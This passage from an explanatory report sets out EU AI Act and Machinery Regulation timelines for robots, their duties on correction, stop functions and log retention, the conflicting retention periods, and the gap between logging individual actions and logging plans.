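| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, for the uses listed in its Annex III |
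| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in certain other products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the first date, and the amending regulation gives the others. None of these oversight duties therefore applies yet, as of December 2026.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that the Machinery Regulation already forbids a machine from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that it be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. They point out that the second rule is unclear for highly autonomous robots, since "correct" could mean changing an action as it happens or sending a software update later.

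The Machinery Regulation requires data about safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues consider these periods contradictory. The new machinery requirements will also have to reflect the AI Act's rule on logs. A robot that deletes its raw observations after 15 minutes, as H²-EMV can by default, might break the one-year rule if those observations were part of a safety-related decision.

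According to Perlo and colleagues, the technical standard ISO 10218:2025 gives guidance on assessing and reducing the risks of industrial robots, including through functions that stop the robot. IEEE 7001, one of a series of voluntary standards, covers the transparency of autonomous systems.

The provisions described here do not distinguish between a plan and a single action. The AI Act refers to a system's operation and output, and the Machinery Regulation refers to its actions, task and decisions. Unless the new machinery requirements cover plans and operators, a manufacturer could record every action without keeping the information an investigator would need to trace why the robot took it.
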